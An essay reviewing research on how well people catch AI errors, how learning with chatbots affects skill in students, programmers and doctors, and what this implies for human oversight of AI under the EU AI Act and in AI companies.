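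Warnings are easier still to add, and ChatGPT already displays one. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested a warning on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were learning to solve pairs of equations. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them hints. Some pupils, chosen at random, read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The rest read only that they should pay careful attention to its messages.

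The warned pupils asked for more hints than the others (1.09 per step compared with 0.75), but made about as many errors and took about as long. Since Maddox never made a mistake, the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped pupils catch one. The extra hints also came from Maddox, so they weren't an independent check on its advice. Pupils may simply have asked for them because they felt less sure of themselves.

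*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) expresses scepticism about such notices, noting that errors are particularly hard to detect for learners who are already confused, and these learners are the most likely to ask for help.

### Do experts do better?

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowd workers, people who do small tasks online for pay. Everyone took a short training module on how to praise a student effectively, then judged whether examples of praise met the standard. In most rounds they saw a verdict from GPT-4, sometimes with an explanation. The researchers arranged for 80% of the verdicts to be right, including the first five in each round.

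The paper's average rates of overreliance, 66% for tutors and 74% for crowd workers, include the rounds without AI. The table separates them.

| | Tutors | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong on the same kind of example without AI | 52% | 54% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 18% | 11% |
| Wrong on the same kind of example without AI | 25% | 22% |
| Overall accuracy with AI | 72% | 76% |

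Tutors resisted bad advice better than crowd workers did, but they also rejected more good advice. Since most of the advice was good, the tutors ended up less accurate. Wrong verdicts from the AI raised the error rate by 18 points for tutors and 26 for crowd workers, while right verdicts lowered it by 7 points for tutors and about 12 for crowd workers. The AI's effect on tutors was roughly two thirds of its effect on crowd workers in both directions, so tutors seem to have been more reluctant to follow it in general rather than better at spotting its mistakes.

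Without AI, tutors were also no better than crowd workers at judging praise. The study may therefore mostly compare people who think of themselves as experts with people who don't, although people often describe it as comparing experts with novices. Written explanations made both groups follow the AI's wrong verdicts more often.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all three levels of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the inexperienced, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the very experienced. A hospital that tested these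 radiologists only when the suggestions were correct would have seen no difference between the groups.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a recent simulation with 20 radiology residents, found an even larger effect of training. The odds ratio for the more advanced residents was 0.09, so if a junior resident had an even chance of being swayed by the AI, a senior one would have a chance of about 8%. The true effect could be much smaller, because the study had so few residents and they read written case descriptions instead of scans. But the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI outputs, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

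Experienced doctors still make these mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer, which cited passages from guidelines and textbooks, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

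In the 48 cases where the physician had the right answer and the assistant had a wrong one, the physician gave way 17 times (35%). Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues who were right, confident and without feedback gave way 38 to 48% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the students' assistant argued with them while the physicians' assistant only displayed its answer and sources, and not all the physicians were confident. Still, it suggests that much of experts' advantage comes from having the right answer to begin with, and that experts who have it may not be much less likely than novices to give it up.

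The physicians had to say whether each cited passage supported the assistant's answer. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no passage did, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The assistant's answers in these cases were wrong, so no passage could really have supported them, but a passage can be about the right disease without establishing the answer.

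These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. A physician who was already inclined to agree may have read the passages more generously. Still, people usually recommend citations because they make answers easier to check, and here the citations may have taken the place of checking.

### What students do with AI's real mistakes

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the AI's errors. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead let GPT-4o make its own. They recruited 318 university students to learn a subject none of them had studied before, either Python or game theory, and gave two thirds of them access to the model.

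Of the 158 game theory students with access to the model, the researchers classed 24 (15%) as error-correctors because they had replaced a wrong answer from the model with a right one. Another 47 mostly copied its answers, and 33 did not use it on the assignment. The similar figure from the statistics experiment is a share of errors rather than students, so the agreement between the two means little.

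Students who did better on a quiz about the prerequisites were more likely to try problems first, question the model's answers or correct them. In game theory, each step up a three-level scale of prior knowledge was associated with a 16-percentage-point rise in that likelihood. After the session, students who had used GPT-4o were less worried about inaccurate answers than the control group. This was reasonable in Python, where the model made almost no mistakes, but in game theory it may have been partly because they had missed errors.

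Knowing the material doesn't guarantee that students will use their knowledge. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RelianceScope*, studied 79 students in a web programming course who built a to-do list application with a chatbot's help. In 44% of interactions, the students let the chatbot decide what help to give and accepted its response as given, which was the most reliant pattern. They relied on it in similar ways whether or not they had already mastered the relevant programming. The study did not examine how often they accepted errors.

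The main evidence against the view that students over-trust AI is a field study, *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025). *Do Students Rely on AI?* analysed 315 conversations from autumn 2023, in which 182 students at an American university used ChatGPT-4 on short science, mathematics and economics quizzes. More students ignored good advice and failed (46) than followed wrong advice and failed (13). The paper concludes that students did not over-rely on AI.

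| ChatGPT's advice | Conversations | Student followed it | Followed it and answered wrongly | Ignored it and answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 | 66 | 46 |
| Right but irrelevant | 47 | 2 | 1 | 39 |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 | 13 | 17 |

A note in the paper gives the number of students who followed irrelevant advice and failed as 46, but its results give 1. The correct number must be 1, because the counts add up to 315 and match the percentages in the text only with that figure. The note seems to have repeated the 46 from another category.

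ChatGPT gave good advice in 212 conversations and wrong advice in 56. Students ignored the good advice and failed in 46 of the 212 (22%), and followed the wrong advice and failed in 13 of the 56 (23%). The two mistakes were therefore about equally common when students had the chance to make them. Comparing 46 with 13 is misleading because ChatGPT gave good advice almost four times as often as wrong advice.

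Students followed 62% of the good advice and 54% of the wrong advice, a gap that chance could easily produce. They relied on ChatGPT only moderately, but they seem to have had little idea when to trust it. Measurement error may partly explain the small gap. GPT-4o did most of the labelling and agreed with human experts a little over 85% of the time, and mislabelled conversations would make good and wrong advice look more alike. It is also odd that 17 of the 30 students who followed wrong advice got the right answer.

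The students were new to ChatGPT, which had just replaced the human peers who normally led their sessions. Nearly half used it for only one problem. Students today probably follow AI more readily, but I doubt this makes them better at telling good advice from bad.

Half of those who followed good advice still got the answer wrong. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy and got it, but then divided 100 by 20, the temperature in degrees Celsius. Another student with the same formula converted the temperature to kelvins, divided by 293, and got the right answer. Students have long made the same kind of mistake with calculators, by entering the wrong number.

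### Learning from feedback that is always wrong

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to receive either no feedback on twelve mathematics problems or AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time, or always wrong. Surprisingly, learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got none.

They were also more confused and spent longer on the problems. The researchers think the learners noticed something was off and thought harder as a result. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising the wrong feedback.

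This is good evidence that wrong feedback need not ruin learning if people notice it. But feedback that is wrong every time is easy to notice. Feedback that was wrong half the time was more like a real chatbot's, though with far more errors, and the learners who received it showed no statistically significant gain. The tests before and after the feedback also used the same questions, so the gains may not extend to new ones.

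### Why plant errors when models keep improving?

One could dismiss many of these experiments because they used weak or sabotaged models, and today's models make fewer mistakes. For a study of how often AI is wrong, that would be a serious objection. But when researchers plant the errors, they decide how often the tool is wrong, and what they measure is the person's detection rate. With an error rate e and a detection rate d, the share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is

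e × (1 − d)

If a learner catches 15% of the tool's errors, cutting the tool's error rate from 10% to 1% reduces undetected errors from 8.5% of answers to 0.85%. All of that improvement comes from the tool. The learner still misses 85% of the errors that remain, and a better model doesn't obviously help her find them.

Researchers also have more need to plant errors as models improve. Yi and colleagues could not study error correction in Python because GPT-4o made so few errors. Chanda and colleagues relied on their assistant's own mistakes, and among 736 decisions they found only 48 cases in which a physician who had the right answer saw a wrong one from the assistant. If the assistant had been wrong on 1% of questions, they could have expected about five such cases.

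However, the detection rate varies with the conditions. Rare errors are harder to catch, so an experiment that plants many errors will probably make people look more vigilant than they are. Asking participants to report errors, and paying them for it, should have the same effect.

Studies that plant errors don't measure how often real ones occur, and that rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by an AI tutor in British classrooms and found factual errors in five. But a tutor that tells a child her work is correct when it isn't misleads her as surely as one that gets a fact wrong. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children learning Scratch, a simple programming language, shared their screens with Google's Gemini. Gemini missed the child's mistake in 371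 of the 555 classroom cases where there was one (67%), compared with 8 of 45 in the pilot.

Chatbots may fail to follow a teacher's instructions more often than they give incorrect content. *EduWild* (2026) found this in 900 conversations between adult learners and chatbots that teachers had set up. A learner who has never seen the instructions can hardly notice these failures.

Planted errors also can't show how subtle real ones are. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined AI feedback on a statistics exam, separates errors that students can easily spot, such as a stray wrong word, from convincing explanations that teach them something false. Many of these explanations left out something the student needed rather than saying something plainly wrong. Such omissions are difficult to plant and score because there is no single false statement to report.

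Real errors can also be very consistent. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) asked each chatbot each physics question 30 times. When the chatbots were wrong, they tended to choose the same wrong option, whereas students' wrong answers were spread over several. High average scores sometimes hid complete failure on particular questions, and repeating one of those questions would rarely have exposed the mistake.

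The 15% figure therefore applies to one set of errors in one statistics course. With rigged calculators, the rate also varied widely from one error to another. Developers seem likely to remove the obvious mistakes first, and if they do, novices will catch an even smaller share of the rest.

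## Does learning with AI leave people less able to check it?

A learner who misses most of a chatbot's errors may get better at catching them with practice, or the chatbot may do so much of the work that she never improves. Researchers could find out by teaching one group with AI and another without it, then giving both groups the same chatbot with planted errors and comparing how many each group catches. The best-known trials skipped that last step and measured what people could do once the AI was gone. Few asked people to find mistakes.

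The results still matter for checking, because someone who can't do a task will usually struggle to judge it.

### Mathematics practice in a Turkish high school

For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students different kinds of help with mathematics. In each of four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or devices. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

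The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in how students practiced. Some students had only their textbooks and notes. Others had a GPT-4 chat window much like ChatGPT. The rest had a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also given this tutor the correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

Students with textbooks scored 28% on the practice problems. The open chatbot raised scores by about 14 points and the hint-giving tutor by 36. On the exam, the textbook group averaged 32%, and students who had practised with the open chatbot scored 5.4 points lower (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10), a relative drop of 17%. Students who had practised with the tutor did about as well as the textbook group.

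GPT-4 was weak at mathematics by today's standards. When the researchers asked it each of 57 practice problems ten times, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But its mistakes do not seem to explain the lower exam scores. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that faulty reasoning from the chatbot lowered students' scores on the practice problem where it occurred, but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problem. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that most were copying. A current model would give them better answers to copy, but that probably wouldn't help them in the exam.

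The practice scores also suggest that students caught few of the errors. By the paper's estimates, the open chatbot raised scores by about 36 points on a problem it always got right and lowered them by about 9 on a problem where its reasoning was always wrong. If students had spotted the wrong answers and solved the problems themselves, they should have scored about as well as the textbook group. The chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as its reasoning errors, although high school students should have found the arithmetic easier to check.

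Students with the open version of the chatbot did not realize they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutor version wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) came closer to testing whether people can find errors. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

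The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the researchers did the work. The effect size was 0.74. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but chance could explain that difference.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked programmers to find and diagnose faults in code. Shen and Tamkin included these because people need that skill to supervise AI. They suggest, plausibly, that programmers without AI got more practice at debugging because they ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. But the researchers had not planned to compare types of question, and a 14-question quiz with 26 people in each group can't reliably show which type had the largest gap.

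How people used the assistant may matter as much as whether they had one. Four programmers repeatedly asked it to find faults or confirm that their code was right. They took the longest and averaged 24% on the quiz, the lowest average of any group. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and weaker programmers may have chosen to ask for more checks, but anyone who leaves the checking to the AI gets no practice at it.

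Newer tools leave the user even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game like tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files directly. Others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users built more accurate games but were much worse at answering questions about their own code, such as what a piece of it was for (effect size above 0.8).

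When they used the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. A teacher could not have told the novices from the experts by looking only at the finished games. The comparison group also had some help from AI, so the experiment does not show how either group would have compared with students working without it.

None of these results is a detection rate, but the first rigged-calculator study, in which the odds of suspicion rose about 2.5 times with each standard deviation of numeracy, allows a guess. The Turkish students who had used the open chatbot were 0.19 standard deviations behind their comparison group, and the programmers who had used AI were 0.74 behind theirs. If skill matters as much in these subjects, a person who would otherwise have a 20% chance of noticing an error would have a 17% chance with the students'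 deficit. With the programmers' deficit, her odds would be

0.25 × 2.5^(−0.74) ≈ 0.13

which is a chance of about 11%. The guess could be well off, because numeracy is a broad ability that people build up over years, while the quiz tested an hour's learning.

### Doctors after AI arrived

The programmers had no knowledge of Trio to lose, but Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors who had skills to lose. The 19 doctors, who worked at four Polish centres, had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. It ran on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after its introduction.

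In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%). At the old rate, they would have found them in about 184, or 39 more. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

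Of the trials here, this one came closest to measuring checking in real work, since a doctor has to notice any adenoma the AI misses. But the design is weak, because anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered the detection rate.

The workload also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Budzyń and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they inspect the colon.

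The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. The researchers did not know the reason for more than a third of the patients' colonoscopies.

The results with AI switched on give some support to these objections. Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials suggest that AI raises the rate by about 8 points, so the rate with AI should have been above 28.4% if nothing else had changed. A busier clinic or healthier patients could explain the shortfall, but so could doctors who had begun to search less carefully whether the AI was on or off. The difference between the two rates is also small enough to be chance.

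A comparison with centres that did not introduce AI that winter would have helped. If their detection rates had also fallen, AI would be an unlikely cause. Budzyń and colleagues ask for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI. A study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues may be evidence against a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it "a reassuring signal".

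### Why other trials report gains

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI they liked, and about two thirds did. Students outside this group could search the web but not use AI.

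On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who had had access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, an effect size of 0.27. The test had only five questions, so the gap was about a third of a question per student. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead on a ten-question test.

The most likely reason the results differ from the Turkish trial's is that the AI mostly saved the American students work that their test did not cover. Those with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and the test was about the subject matter. In Turkey, the AI solved mathematics problems, and the exam then asked students to solve similar ones. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the American students' unaided essays a week later were also slightly better in style and relevance. But students who had used AI mainly to explain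 things kept their gains better than those who had used it to draft text.

The same pattern appears across other trials. Contractor and Reyes collected results from 13 randomised experiments and found an average effect of 0.18 in favour of AI. Losses often came from experiments where AI could do the practice for learners, and gains from those where it coached them.

Such averages depend on which test a reviewer counts. The table shows the difference between groups on aided and unaided measures, in standard deviations where possible. The aided figures for the Turkish trial are its practice results divided by the spread of scores in the textbook group.

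| Study | While people had AI | Without AI | Did it test finding errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | +0.48 | −0.19 | No |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | +1.26 | −0.01 | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | No clear gain in speed | −0.74 | Yes, in some quiz questions |
| Balepur and colleagues | More accurate code | Below −0.8 on understanding | No |
| Contractor and Reyes | Little change in essay quality | +0.27 | No |
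| Budzyń and colleagues | 25.3% detection | 22.4% detection, down from 28.4% | Adenomas, but not the AI's errors |

The practice scores from Turkey show two large benefits, but the exam scores from the same lessons show one loss and one result close to zero, so a reviewer who counted only the practice scores would be misled. The early calculator trials had the same problem.

Even when a reviewer counts the right tests, published trials may overstate the benefits. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on learning and researchers run many trials with 30 students in each group. The standard error of each result is about √(2/30) ≈ 0.26, so one trial in forty will show a significant gain (above about 0.5) by chance. If journals published only those trials, the average published effect would be about 0.6.

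*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Boolzen and colleagues of AI use in science and technology teaching. They found a positive average effect on learning, but after they corrected for publication bias, the evidence favoured no overall effect. The results also varied enormously, and the range they would expect for a new study ran from harm to benefit, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular use of AI.

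The comparison group can bias results in either direction. If students with AI also get extra lessons, researchers may credit the chatbot with the benefits of the lessons. If students in the comparison group secretly use AI, any real effect will look smaller. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. At that rate, a true loss of 10 points could appear as a loss of about 6.5.

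Most trials are also short. The Turkish students took their exam minutes after practising, and the programmers took their quiz within the hour, so neither result shows what happens over a year. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects between shorter and longer courses or between types of assessment. This is some evidence that the reported gains aren't just a product of short trials, though meta-analyses often lack the data to detect such differences.

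In a two-year randomised trial in 18 American middle schools, the AI tutor Khanmigo raised standardised test scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026, *Turning Errors into Successes*). Pupils had to ask the tutor for help, and they used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes.

### Teaching designs that protect skill

The hint-giving tutor in Turkey prevented the loss that the open chatbot caused, so using AI does not by itself cause the harm. But the researchers changed two things at once. The tutor withheld answers, and it had the correct solutions, which made its advice more reliable. The chatbot's errors seem to have done little damage to exam scores, which suggests that withholding answers mattered more.

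Asher and colleagues tested a tutor that stepped in without being asked. They recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Each tried three similar problems and got feedback after every attempt. One group saw only the correct answer, another also saw a standard explanation, and a third saw an explanation of their own mistake as well. The fourth group chatted with a tutor based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which asked questions to lead them to the answer.

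One participant had to calculate the fencing for a yard with a 10-foot gate in one side, and left that whole side out of the equation. The tutor first asked for the perimeter without a gate. It then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only part of it, and the participant corrected the equation.

With this kind of help, people corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64%). The tutor was still there, so that figure alone is little evidence of learning. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, they scored 9 points higher than the groups that had read explanations, an effect size of 0.24. The advantage was only just statistically significant and applied only to the kinds of problem they had practised. They had also spent 13 minutes on the session, compared with about 7 for the others, and people might have done just as well by spending the extra time on more problems.

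People who read the explanations felt better prepared than those who saw only the right answer, but did not reliably score higher. Explaining each person's own mistake did not reliably help either. A learner who asks a chatbot why she was wrong may therefore become more confident without learning more than she would have from the right answer alone.

Everyone in this experiment attempted each problem before getting help, so the experiment can't show how much the attempt contributed. The best evidence for attempting first comes from research on calculators, where third-graders who were weak at multiplication learned more by working out the answers before seeing them. The tutor in Turkey also required students to show their work before getting help, but the trial did not test that rule separately.

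These designs protect people's ability to do the work, which should help them check it. Mahmoud proposes directly teaching students to check AI output, by giving them a mix of examples that are correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or right for the wrong reason. Students would also need an independent way to judge each output, such as running a test or consulting the documentation. Mahmoud does not report a trial of the idea.

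The exercises need to include correct answers, because if every one contained a mistake, a student could get full marks by rejecting everything. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and that after training one student rejects 16 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, while another rejects 16 wrong and 64 right. Both catch 80% of the wrong answers, but the second student also rejects 80% of the right ones, so she has learned only to be suspicious. A trial would have to count both the wrong answers students accept and the right answers they reject, and use errors unlike those in the exercises to see whether the skill carried over.

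For people who are already skilled, the usual proposal is regular work without AI. In a letter with the same title as the colonoscopy study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that hospitals schedule such periods and monitor doctors' performance with and without AI separately. This seems prudent, but the Polish doctors already worked without AI on some days and their unaided detection rate still fell, so if AI caused the drop, occasional days without it were not enough to prevent it.

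### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A low score on an unaided test can mean that a student learned less than her classmates or that she lost skill she already had. Suppose they all score 50 before a course. Those who learn without AI reach 70, while she learns with it and reaches 60. She has improved half as much as they have. If she had dropped to 45, she would have lost skill. A researcher who gives only a final test can't tell these cases apart.

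*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly distinguishes using an ability from forming a new one. It argues that reassuring histories of earlier technologies assume people kept acquiring skills in the usual way. This was largely true in the calculator trials, where pupils still had ordinary arithmetic lessons, but a student who hands every exercise to a chatbot may never learn that way.

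The evidence on learners is mostly about skills they never acquired. The programmers started with no knowledge of Trio. The Turkish students had studied their topics before, but they are unlikely to have forgotten much mathematics in a 90-minute session, so the open chatbot probably kept them from learning as much as the other students. Both experiments assigned participants randomly, so we can be fairly confident that the AI caused the weaker learning.

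*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) adds an initial test without AI. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for AI did worse in the final round. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, which would exaggerate the effect, but ability wasn't the only influence, since people also asked more often when help was cheaper.

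Experience in a field doesn't prevent this. Even experienced people are novices when they take up an unfamiliar tool. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers with AI scored lower on average than those without it at every level of experience, including among those who had been coding for seven years or more.

Very able learners may still avoid the problem, perhaps because they use AI differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. People whose practice showed more signs of AI use improved more slowly, unless they had entered elite international contests. These contests do not allow AI, so the entrants may be people who had used it without letting it replace their practice. The study is correlational, and people may have turned to AI because they were already losing interest.

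The colonoscopy study is the main evidence on whether AI erodes skills that experienced professionals already have, but it is too weak to show that it does. Even if AI caused the fall in detection, Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Van de Sande and colleagues think doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, and compare this to what happened with calculators and autopilot. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully could presumably recover faster than one who has forgotten what to look for, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

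Trainee doctors could be affected more than the students or the experienced doctors, because they may start using AI before they have learned to search without it. In another letter about the colonoscopy study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. They worry that trainees will learn to look for the AI's markers instead of for polyps. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors agree that the effect on less experienced doctors needs study, and say evidence on it is still scarce.

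## What does the calculator record predict about human oversight of AI?

Trainee doctors who learn to look for an AI's markers instead of polyps will later become the specialists hospitals expect to catch the AI's mistakes. Oversight means judging AI outputs and correcting or stopping the wrong ones. Legislators and employers increasingly depend on it, so it matters whether overseers can recognise a mistake.

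### What oversight asks of people now

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias. Under *Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

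These duties do not apply yet. The rules for the uses listed above were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

Neither article sets a detection rate or requires anyone to measure one. Awareness of over-reliance alone is a weak safeguard, since the warning Jones and colleagues gave their students did little to protect them.

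Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If two people work independently and each catches 80% of false matches, 4% will get past both, but that rises to 49% if each catches 30%.

AI companies already rely heavily on oversight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, with engineers "directing and reviewing". By October the figure was 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's research staff get 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of their own. People had to step in at least once in over half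 of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

The history of calculators suggests five predictions about how well people will do this work.

### Prediction 1: people who already have a skill will keep most of it, and learners are at risk

Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons did about as well at pencil-and-paper arithmetic as other pupils. The clearest signs of harm were among children who were still learning their multiplication facts. If AI follows this pattern, today's experienced reviewers will stay good at catching errors, but the people who replace them may never become as good.

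The evidence on learners fits the prediction so far, since the Turkish students and the programmers new to a library both learned less with AI that could do the work for them. The evidence is weaker for experienced people, because busier clinics could explain the drop in the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate.

Calculator studies are a poor guide to what happens to experienced adults, because they mostly followed pupils for weeks or months. Adults may also keep a skill but stop using it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", though he could presumably still find a bug if he looked.

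An employer could test the prediction by randomly assigning experienced reviewers and trainees to work with or without AI for a year, then asking everyone to find planted errors without AI. The first half of the prediction would be wrong if experienced reviewers who had used AI caught far fewer errors than those who hadn't. The second half would be wrong if trainees who had used AI caught as many errors as those who hadn't.

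### Prediction 2: results with AI will rise while unaided results stay flat, hiding any loss

Calculators clearly raised pupils' computation scores in aided tests but hardly changed them in unaided ones. Anyone who saw only the aided results would have thought pupils had become better at arithmetic.

AI has produced larger gaps between aided and unaided results. For example, the Turkish students with the open chatbot did much better in practice but worse in the exam. Unaided results can also improve, though. The American students who could use AI for their essays learned more about their topics.

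Employers mostly see the work people do with AI's help. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. This is a large improvement in the work, but the figure doesn't measure whether engineers could spot the failures in the other 24%.

The prediction would be wrong if people's results with AI turned out to be a good guide to their skill without it. For example, researchers might find that the teams whose work with AI improved most also improved most at finding planted errors without AI.

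### Prediction 3: knowledge will raise detection more than rewards do

More numerate students were more suspicious of the rigged calculators, while a chance to win a gift card made no clear difference. People learning statistics from a faulty chatbot reported few of its errors, even though the researchers paid them to report errors.

The inequality for when checking is worthwhile, p × d × L > c, gives a general reason to expect this. A reward for catching errors adds to L, the loss avoided, but L is multiplied by d, the chance that a check reveals the error. Someone who can't recognise the error therefore gains little by looking harder.

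The Decoder reports that AI agents rewrote a statistical software package so that it ran two to twenty times faster, but early versions of two advanced methods contained errors that were hard to see in the output. Researchers found one of these errors only by running a detailed calibration test on synthetic data, and a novice would not have known to run that test just because they were offered a bonus.

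Experiments have mostly used small rewards, but people may behave differently when their reputation or job is at stake. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Accountability may therefore reduce overreliance even where small rewards such as gift cards don't, at least for people who know enough to check.

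To compare training with incentives directly, researchers could randomly assign novices to receive training, a large bonus for each seeded error they find, both, or neither. The prediction fails if the bonus alone raises detection more than training alone does, after subtracting false alarms.

### Prediction 4: training that preserves checking will work, but will fade without support

After the Calculator-Aware Number project ended, teachers at its former schools kept much of the approach, and their pupils still did more arithmetic in their heads than children elsewhere. This suggests that good habits can survive if teachers keep supporting them. It doesn't show how quickly the habits fade when that support stops, so this prediction has the weakest support of the five.

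The evidence on AI is only about training. In Turkey, an AI tutor that gave hints protected students' exam scores, but the study covered only four sessions. Nobody has yet followed people trained to check AI into workplaces that give them no time to do so.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a lasting form of support called comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of AI research or engineering and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI's help, as in an oral examination. At least one of them must be able to answer each important question. If nobody can, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until someone understands it. When an expert leaves, colleagues who keep building on important work have about two months to show they understand it.

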